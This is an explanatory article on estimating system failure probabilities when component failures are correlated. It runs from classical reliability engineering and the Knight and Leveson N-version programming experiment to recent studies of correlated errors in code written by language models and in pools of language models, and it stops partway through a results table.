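# Estimating how often AI systems fail when their failures are linked

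## What a failure probability is, and why two of them cannot simply be multiplied

Reliability engineers estimate how often a system will fail, usually by starting with its parts. They estimate how often each component fails, establish which combinations of failed components bring down the whole system, and use both to calculate the system's failure probability. They do this because they often can't measure the system's failure rate directly. In *Estimating Probability of Failure of a Complex System Based on Partial Information*, Jacob, Dubois and colleagues put the usual ceiling for a catastrophic event at one in a billion, and no test programme can run an aircraft often enough to observe a rate that low.

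Multiplying two components' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Developers now build AI systems from components too, such as a model that drafts, another that checks, a filter that screens the result, and a person who approves it. If a model fails to refuse one attack in a hundred and a filter misses one in a hundred, multiplying gives one attack in ten thousand getting past both. The true rate can be a hundred times higher if the filter misses the same attacks that the model fails to refuse.

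### Failures, demands and exposure

A system fails when it does not deliver the required service under the stated conditions. A demand is one request for that service. For a nuclear plant's protection system, a demand is an occasion when the plant needs protecting. For a language model, it may be a single prompt or a whole billing dispute over several turns, and whoever makes the estimate has to choose which to count. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on one request drawn from its real use.

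Engineers describe that real use with an operational profile, the probability distribution over the kinds of request a system receives. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the failure probability as a sum over all possible demands x:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here P(x) is the share of demand x in the operational profile, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. (If a language model answers the same prompt differently from run to run, f(x) is the fraction of runs that fail.) A fault that no user's request ever reaches adds nothing to p. In 1984, E. N. Adams found faults that came close to this in nine large IBM software products. By Zhao's account, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years, on average. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year,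 while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

Some systems, such as cars, run continuously instead of responding to separate demands. Engineers count their failures against exposure, the number of chances to fail, which can be measured in miles for a car and in hours, tasks or tool calls for other systems. For AI algorithms, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, prefer the number of calls to the algorithm over calendar time. A failure rate cannot be calculated without a measure of exposure. Hong and colleagues reviewed the 126 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, and related 72 of them to reliability, of which 29 involved deaths or injuries. These counts cannot give a failure probability because the database does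 not record how many times the same systems worked.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a specified number of future tasks without failing. If the failure probability is 1% per task, the chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that the tasks are unrelated. The paper's model covers only tasks that each start in a fresh session with no memory of the previous one, where this assumption is defensible.

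### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right. Subtracting it from 100% gives the model's failure rate on that test set. That rate is the probability of failure in use only if the test set matches the operational profile, and one model can have very different failure probabilities for different people. Zhao quotes an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of someone's requests resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41%. The plain average, 27%, is right only for someone whose requests are split evenly between the two.

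Benchmark designers also have good reasons to pick hard questions. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which samples demands as they would arrive in service and supports a decision about release. A benchmark of difficult problems resembles debug testing. Testers can correct for the surplus of hard cases by weighting each result according to how often such a case occurs in use, but only if the tests cover every kind of demand in the profile. Results can also depend on how a prompt is written. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A test that uses one fixed phrasing per question does not measure this variation.

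Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy measures capability, and that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it states what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, and the evidence. Their definition of failure includes unacceptable conduct on the way to a correct answer, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy. The operating conditions include the intended users, the inputs, the tools the system relies on and any adversaries it may meet. The evidence holds only for the configuration that the engineers tested, so a new prompt, tool or model version requires retesting whatever the change affects.

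Assessors will probably disagree most about what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues even count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, but many users would not. Two assessors who differ on this will report different failure probabilities for identical outputs, even if both count correctly.

Zhao illustrates a complete claim with an invented example about a customer-support model. The unit is one billing-dispute conversation, with the mix of customers the service actually gets. The operator accepts the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. Serious failures include materially wrong billing advice and leaked account details.

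### Chance and ignorance

The claim needs a bound because nobody observes a failure probability directly. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This is chance variation, and more tosses do not remove it. Doubt about whether the coin is fair is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and more tosses reduce it. Assessing software involves both. A frozen, deterministic program in a fixed state fails on the same inputs every time, so nothing in the program is random. But the assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures (epistemic uncertainty) or which inputs users will send next (chance).

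Suppose testers sample conversations independently from the operational profile, and 1.8% of them end in a serious failure. The true probability could be higher, because the sample may by chance contain unusually few failures. A confidence interval is a range around the observed proportion that accounts for this chance variation. Its 95% upper bound is calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the test, gives a value at or above the true probability at least 95% of the time. In Zhao's example the bound is 2.9%. Thirteen failures in 720 conversations would give about those two figures. The estimate meets the 2.5% criterion but the bound does not, so the evidence does not support acceptance, although the true probability may well be below 2.5%.

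A bound of this kind covers only sampling error. It relies on the assumptions that the sampled conversations match real use, the grading was correct, and the tests were independent. If each user's ten requests all succeed or all fail together, two thousand answers to two hundred users may provide only as much information as two hundred independent observations.

Bayesian statistics starts instead with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability that expresses what the assessor believes before the test. The test results update the prior to a posterior, which expresses what the assessor believes afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the setting with a coin that shows 3 heads in 10 tosses. An assessor who began by treating every possible bias as equally plausible ends with a posterior whose average is 33%. If the prior instead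 carried the same weight as 10 heads in 20 earlier tosses, the average is 43%. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two averages would be nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.4%. Good systems rarely fail, so assessors tend to have limited evidence, as with the ten tosses, and their choice of prior noticeably affects the answer. Where nothing justifies a single prior, an assessor can use a set of priors and report the range of posteriors.

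### How failures interact

Combining two components introduces a new uncertainty about how their failures are linked.

Two failures may have a shared cause. Two pumps might stop because the same flood reached both, or two language models might give the same wrong answer because both learned it from the same web page. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the development of methods for them, and date the first modelling guideline to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The industry had a strong motive, since a common cause can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing a spare component in case the first one fails.

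Failures can also be linked by error propagation, in which an error in one stage raises the chance of an error in a later stage. For example, a misread figure at the start of a calculation makes a wrong total likely, even if the addition step works as designed.

The failures hardest to find by testing components separately are those that occur only when several conditions combine. Pan and colleagues describe an AI assistant for maintenance work that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and the technician accepts it, which leads to an incorrect action, though no component appears to have failed on its own. In such a case, there may be no component failure rate to put into a formula.

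Jacob and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which additional failures keep the system working. A subsystem with many sensors checks itself by adding up how far the readings stray from their expected values, and a backup takes over when the total passes a threshold. If one sensor dies, the total may stay below the threshold, so the fault goes undetected and the system fails. If every sensor dies, the total passes the threshold, the backup takes over, and the system keeps working.

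### Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred

Suppose two safeguards each have a 1% probability of failure per demand, and harm follows only if both fail on the same demand. Multiplying these probabilities as if the failures were unrelated gives the independence product, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The two 1% figures on their own guarantee much less. For components with failure probabilities P₁ and P₂, Jacob and colleagues give the limits

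max(P₁ + P₂ − 1, 0) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(P₁, P₂)

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly, although they were already implicit in George Boole's work. The proof starts from the four possible outcomes of any demand: both components fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails. If both fail with probability b, then only the first fails with probability P₁ − b, only the second fails with probability P₂ − b, and neither fails with the remaining probability, 1 − P₁ − P₂ + b.

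None of these four probabilities can be negative, so b must be at least 0. It also can't exceed the smaller of P₁ and P₂, or one of the "alone" probabilities would be negative, and it can't be less than P₁ + P₂ − 1, or the "neither" probability would be negative. Every value of b within these limits gives a valid set of four probabilities, so P₁ and P₂ alone can't narrow the range further.

For the two safeguards, the limits are 0 and 1%. The joint probability is 0 if they never fail on the same demand, and 1% if the second fails every time the first does and so adds no protection. Two safeguards have four possible combinations of success and failure, each with its own probability, while n components have 2ⁿ. Linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a sum under constraints, can still find the limits, but Jacob and colleagues note that the calculation takes unrealistically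 long for large n.

A range from "never" to "one in a hundred" is honest and not much use for a decision. Engineers narrow it by adding an assumption about how much the components share. The simplest version is the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, suggests. It splits each component's failures into those from causes that strike its companion too and those from causes of its own. Let γ be the common-cause fraction, the share of a component's failures that strike the companion as well. (Engineers usually write β, hence the model's name.) For two components that each fail with a small probability p,

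P(both fail) ≈ γp + ((1 − γ)p)²

The first term is the probability that the shared cause disables both safeguards at once, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With p = 1% and γ = 10%, the sum is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. That is about eleven times what multiplying the two failure probabilities would give, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. Once the first safeguard has failed, the second has about an 11% chance of failing instead of 1%. The correlation between the two failures is only about 0.1, which is weak by the standards of many fields.

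Multiplying gives a larger relative error when the safeguards are more reliable. Dividing the formula by p² shows that the true probability is γ/p + (1 − γ)² times the product, a factor that grows as p shrinks. If each safeguard fails on 0.1% of demands and γ stays at 10%, the pair fails about once in 9,900 demands, while the product is one in a million. If each fails on 1% of demands, adding a third safeguard lowers the failure probability only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000 when the shared cause disables all three.

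The model is crude. It assumes that any shared cause makes every component fail, and γ is an estimate that may rest on little evidence. The formula also cannot represent components that tend to fail on different demands. Designers of safeguards hope for this pattern, which would make the true probability of joint failure lower than the product of the individual probabilities.

Uncertainty about a failure rate can link two estimates even when no cause links the failures. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that two identical safeguards each fail on 0.1% of demands or that each fails on 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the assessor's probability that both fail is the average of 0.001² and 0.019², or 0.000181. This is nearly twice the square of 1%, because if one safeguard has the higher rate, so does the other.

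### Redundancy and chains

A redundant system like this one fails only when all its components fail. Many AI systems are instead chains, in which every stage must succeed. For example, a system may have to find a document, extract a figure from it and enter that figure in the right account. A chain of two stages fails with probability P₁ + P₂ − P(both fail). We subtract P(both fail) because P₁ + P₂ double-counts the demands on which both stages fail. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees and event trees to represent whole systems, which can combine both arrangements.

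For two components that each fail on 1% of demands, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| How the failures coincide | Redundant pair (fails if both fail) | Chain of two (fails if either fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 2% |
| Independently | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Common-cause fraction of 10% | 0.108% | 1.89% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

Positive dependence, the tendency of failures to occur together, makes a redundant pair more likely to fail and a chain less likely to fail. In a chain, two failures that coincide spoil one demand instead of two. The effect on the pair is much larger, since the same common-cause fraction that multiplies the pair's failure probability by eleven lowers the chain's by about a twentieth. Dependence can have a larger effect on longer chains. With twenty stages that each have a 1% failure probability, the chain's failure probability is 18.2% if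 the stages fail independently, but it can be anywhere from 1% to 20% depending on how their failures are linked.

This comparison holds each stage's failure rate fixed, and error propagation makes it easy to use the wrong rate. Suppose the second stage of a chain fails on 1% of clean inputs but on half of the inputs the first stage has spoiled. If the first stage spoils 1% of inputs, the second will fail on about 1.5% of demands in service. The whole chain still fails on only 1.99%, because the spoiled demands had already failed. An engineer who multiplies the success rates seen in service, 99% and 98.5%, will get a failure probability of about 2.5%. Multiplying 99% by the second stage's success rate on clean inputs, also 99%, gives the right answer.

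Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless something supports the assumption that the components fail independently. The best support would be a record of how both components performed on the same demands, but such records are scarce. Jacob and colleagues explain that aircraft engineers see too few failures of each component to determine its failure probability exactly, and even fewer failures of two components together, so they cannot measure the correlation.

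Joint failures of the two safeguards are rarer than individual failures, so they are harder to measure. In 1,000 demands, each safeguard would fail about ten times, enough to suggest a rate near 1%. With a common-cause fraction of 10%, the tester should expect about one joint failure, but one such test in three would show none, which is also the most likely result if the safeguards are independent. Joint failures are easier to measure in software than in aircraft parts because a researcher can run two programs on the same million inputs and count how often both fail.

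## Programs written separately that fail on the same inputs

In 1984 John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, counted how often 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs. They wanted to check whether such programs fail independently, as N-version programming assumes. In this technique, several people or teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. If the programs fail independently, a few ordinary ones can make one very reliable system. Airbus already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg.

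### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment. The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Virginia students wrote nine programs and California students wrote eighteen.

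Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, of which only the launch decision was a real output. They counted a run as a failure if the program crashed or if any of the 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

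The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs (just under 1%), and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

The test of independence starts from these individual rates. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

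P₁ = P₀ · Σ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would give about 127 such inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level they used. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

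Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Program 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. Program 25, also from California, failed on only 97 inputs, and program 3 failed on 94 of those.

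Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to misconceptions. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone, or programmers may find their unusual mistakes while debugging and leave the common ones in. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

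Redundancy still helped a good deal. Failure rates for every possible group of three programs can be calculated from the published counts, where a group fails if at least two of its members do. The average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 37. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 1. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that people often cite the experiment as a reason to avoid the technique, although the gain was large. They add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of a particular system.

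### The dispute

Proponents of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the result for years. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in one of Kelly's experiments (0.0007 failures per input, compared with 0.27), but conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. Nobody had run a controlled experiment to test whether a better process reduces coincident failures.

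Avizienis and Lyu also reported different results. Their UCLA team had written six programs in six languages, and among the 82 faults removed before acceptance they found only one identical pair. But a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can cause wrong outputs on the same input, as many did in Knight and Leveson's programs. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates, so their only evidence on independence was the count of identical faults.

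Joseph's objection is stronger. He argued that a voter delivers a wrong answer only if the programs make similar errors, so a majority that fails in different ways should not count as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. The better definition of failure depends on what the system controls. The Swedish railway could turn its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, so only matching errors were dangerous. A flight control system with no backup has to produce a usable answer.

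The critics also thought that the six-page specification left little room for programs to differ, compared with UCLA's 64-page one. Knight and Leveson said theirs was short because it left out the algorithms. UCLA's specified them in detail, which gave its programmers less freedom.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one at UCLA. The average program failed on 0.6% of about 921,000 inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%, and again the failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported the results, and both Knight and Kelly were among its authors. All these experiments used small programs, and most used students, so they don't show how large the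 effect would be in an aircraft.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Two researchers at NASA, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, explained why separate work does not produce independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start by imagining all the programs that people might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the chance that a program chosen at random from this population fails on x. (Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors", and later authors renamed it.) If P(x) is again the share of input x in the operational profile, a randomly chosen program has an average failure probability of

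E[θ] = Σ P(x) · θ(x)

Now choose two programs separately. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) · θ(x)² = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

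P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared mean is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input that arises in use is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and assuming independence underestimates how often the average pair of programs fails on the same input.

Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5, meaning that each program has a 50% chance of failing on them, and the rest have a difficulty of 0. The mean difficulty is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs, or one in 40,000. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or one in 400, which is 100 times as high. The variance of the difficulty, 0.002475, makes up nearly all of the true rate. The rate is higher because one program fails only on hard inputs, and the other program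 fails on half of those.

The programmers in this model have nothing in common except the problem they are solving, and no single event disables both programs. An engineer who fitted the beta-factor model to the programs' failures would still report a common-cause fraction of about 50%.

Knight and Leveson's data fit this account. Their average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while the product of the two programs' failure rates averaged about 0.4 in a million. If the 27 programs were a fair sample of what such students would write, nearly all the joint failures came from the variance.

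Difficult inputs also limit how much voting helps. On an input with difficulty 0.5, a majority of any odd number of programs fails half the time, so in the example above a voting system fails on 0.5% of inputs however many programs vote. Above 0.5, each extra pair of programs makes a wrong majority more likely. Even when inputs are much easier, adding programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input has a difficulty above 0.1. Five programs would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with these difficulties it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee invented the difficulties for illustration, since nobody had measured real ones.

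Estimating θ(x) is difficult because it requires many separately written programs, which no ordinary project has. The formula also describes an average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that an assessor cannot combine two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands and claim one failure in a million, so the assessor has to measure how often the pair fails together.

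### Making programs differ on purpose

If two programmers find the same inputs hard, a manager might try to change what each of them finds hard. One team could use a different language, algorithm or way of testing, which engineers call forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover it. Programs written by method A have one difficulty function, θ_A, and those written by method B have another, θ_B. For one program of each kind,

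P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the failures were independent.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the programs never fail together and the covariance is −0.000025. If half of each set overlaps, the joint failure rate is 0.00125, fifty times the rate for independent programs. For the programs to fail together no more often than independent ones would, the methods can share at most one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

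Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of real programs. It was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in the programs. Littlewood and colleagues called the second case "rather a contrived" one and saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

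Forced diversity, which requires teams to use different development methods, can be worthwhile even if the programs still tend to fail on the same inputs. If two methods produce equally reliable programs on average, a pair that fails only when both programs fail does better with one program from each method. The advantage disappears if one method is sufficiently worse than the other, and for a majority vote among three programs, mixing methods can even increase the probability of failure. Forced diversity can also cause organisational problems. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

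### Code written by language models

N-version programming had only a few specialised uses because writing every program several times was expensive. Language models make extra versions cheap, so researchers have returned to the question of whether the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports Knight and Leveson's test on 48 programs written by AI agents, again with a million inputs. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs, close to the 9,656 for the worst student program in the original test. The failures were not independent. Groups of programs failed on the same inputs even when different agents had written them in different languages.

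In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues asked which kinds of variety help. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination of model, language and prompt produced five programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had used an acceptance test.

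One measure of failure independence compares two programs on the same T tests. If one program fails Fᵢ tests and the other fails Fⱼ, they would share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average if their failures were independent. The score Z is the number of shared failures minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation under independence. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests would share 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they share all four, Z is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3.

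The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. The edge-case score is higher partly because each problem had about twenty edge cases but only ten ordinary tests. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on twenty.

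A positive Z does not prove that the models share bad habits, because the calculation treats every test as equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that even unrelated programmers would score above zero when some tests are harder than others. Two programs from the same model scored higher than two from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases, which is stronger evidence of shared habits. Using the same prompt instead of different ones made a difference of only 0.03.

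Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes among three or five programs to measure how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting. They define redundancy effectiveness as the improvement from voting divided by the improvement it would bring if failures were independent. Suppose single programs solve 88% of problems, a vote solves 91%, and a vote would solve 95% if failures were independent. The effectiveness is then 3/7, or about 0.43.

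They found almost exactly that value: 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Mixing models helped far more than mixing languages or prompts:

| What the programs have in common | Three programs: same | Three programs: mixed | Five programs: same | Five programs: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

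Average reliability, which Nogueira and colleagues define as the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. These levels are hard to interpret because, by the researchers' counts, only about 68% of the programs that survived the filter passed every test. The comparisons between groups probably deserve more weight than the levels. None of the figures gives the probability of failure in use, because the problems and tests do not represent any operational profile.

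The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. One kind of fault thus caused failures on different inputs, whereas Knight and Leveson had found different faults causing failures on the same input. A low Z can therefore make two programs' approaches look more different than they are.

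Mixing models was no more reliable than using the best model alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS (both from OpenAI), scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. When two programs from the weaker model fail on the same test, they can outvote a correct program from the stronger one. The study left out the largest frontier models, partly because of their cost, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest single model before paying for a vote.

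## Sixty-seven language models that miss the same questions

Nogueira and colleagues tested votes among three or five programs. A larger pool is more likely to contain at least one model that gets a given question right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a large pool is wrong. The pool held 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading models of June 2026, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to small ones that anyone can download. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, all 67 models were wrong. Chen writes this share, the all-wrong rate, as β, which is unrelated to the engineers' beta factor.

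### A ceiling for routers, votes and cascades

Developers combine models in several ways. A router chooses one model for each question. A vote returns the most common answer. A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low. Each method returns an answer that some model in the pool gave, so if every model is wrong, the returned answer is wrong. No such method can be right more often than 1 − β, which is 94.8% on the mathematics problems.

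Only a router that finds a right answer whenever the pool contains one would reach this ceiling. Its gain over the best single model would be that model's error rate minus β. The best model solved 83.6% of the problems, so a router could add at most 16.4 − 5.2 = 11.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and Chen suggests using its lower end as a test before building anything. At 3.0%, the ceiling is 97.0% and the largest possible gain is 13.4 points. If running several models costs more than that gain is worth, a developer can decide against building a router.

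The proof does not cover a system in which a model reads other models' drafts and writes a new answer, because the new answer can be right even when every draft is wrong.

Real systems can fall well short of the ceiling. Chen tried four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models, where a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. The best one captured 9% of that gain, and the confidence interval included zero. Another router, the language model GPT-5-mini, read a summary of every model's strengths and then sent every question to the same model. Voting has also fallen short in some tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

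### Three models that are independent in pairs

Developers who combine models usually look at how strongly the errors of each pair are correlated. With three or more models, these correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate. A test of four true-or-false questions is enough to prove it. Suppose models A, B and C could fail in either of two patterns:

| Question | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
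|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. Since a quarter is ½ × ½, any two models are independent and every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in the first pattern and 25% in the second.

The all-wrong rate can also take any value between 0 and 25%. If a share w of questions follows the second pattern and the rest follow the first, the rate is w/4. When w is one half, the rate is 12.5%, the same as if the three models failed independently. The rate cannot exceed 25%, because all three models can't fail together more often than two of them do.

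The example also shows that a low all-wrong rate does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. In the first pattern the ceiling is 100%, but a majority vote gets only 25% of the questions right. In the second the ceiling is 75%, and a majority vote reaches it.

### Predicting the rate with a copula

An engineer with only pairwise data must assume how failures are linked in larger groups. One way to do this is with a copula, a function that combines separate failure probabilities into a joint distribution with a chosen form of dependence. Credit analysts have long used the Gaussian copula, which bases the dependence on the normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) applies it to language models.

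In their model, each language model draws a hidden score from a standard normal distribution on every question, and it is wrong if the score falls below its threshold. The threshold matches the model's error rate. A model that is wrong on 20% of questions has a threshold of −0.84, because 20% of the distribution lies below that value. In the simplest version, model j's score is

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

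All the models share U, which represents how easy the question is, while ξ_j belongs to model j alone. The correlation between any two hidden scores is ρ. If the models have the same threshold τ, then on a question with a given U each of them is wrong with probability

Φ((τ − √ρ · U) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z. This probability plays the part of Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function. For m models, raising it to the power m and averaging over U gives the predicted all-wrong rate.

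Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so an analyst must infer ρ from right and wrong answers. The tetrachoric correlation is the value of ρ that reproduces how often two models are wrong together. It is larger than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which the analyst calculates by scoring each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. For example, two models that are each wrong half the time and have a ρ of 0.5 are both wrong on a third of questions. Independent models would both be wrong on a quarter, so the ordinary correlation is (1/3 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1/3. An analyst who used 1/3 as ρ would predict that both models are wrong on 30.4% of questions instead of 33.3%.

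That error is small for two models and very large for 67. On the mathematics problems, the average ordinary correlation was 0.53 and the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78. A copula with ρ = 0.53 predicts that all the models will be wrong on 0.16% of problems, and the observed rate is 32 times that. With ρ = 0.78 it predicts 2.1%, and the observed rate is about 2.5 times that. Chen admits making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

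### Results for mathematics, code and science

Chen measured the all-wrong rate on several kinds of question. The last column gives the predictions of the simple Gaussian copula with the tetrachoric correlation.

| Test | Models | Missed by all | All-wrong rate (95% interval) | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0 to 8.1%) | 2.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3 to 7.3%) | 0.5% |
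| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6 to 17.6%) | 2.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0 to 3%) | – |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2 to 22.0%) | – |

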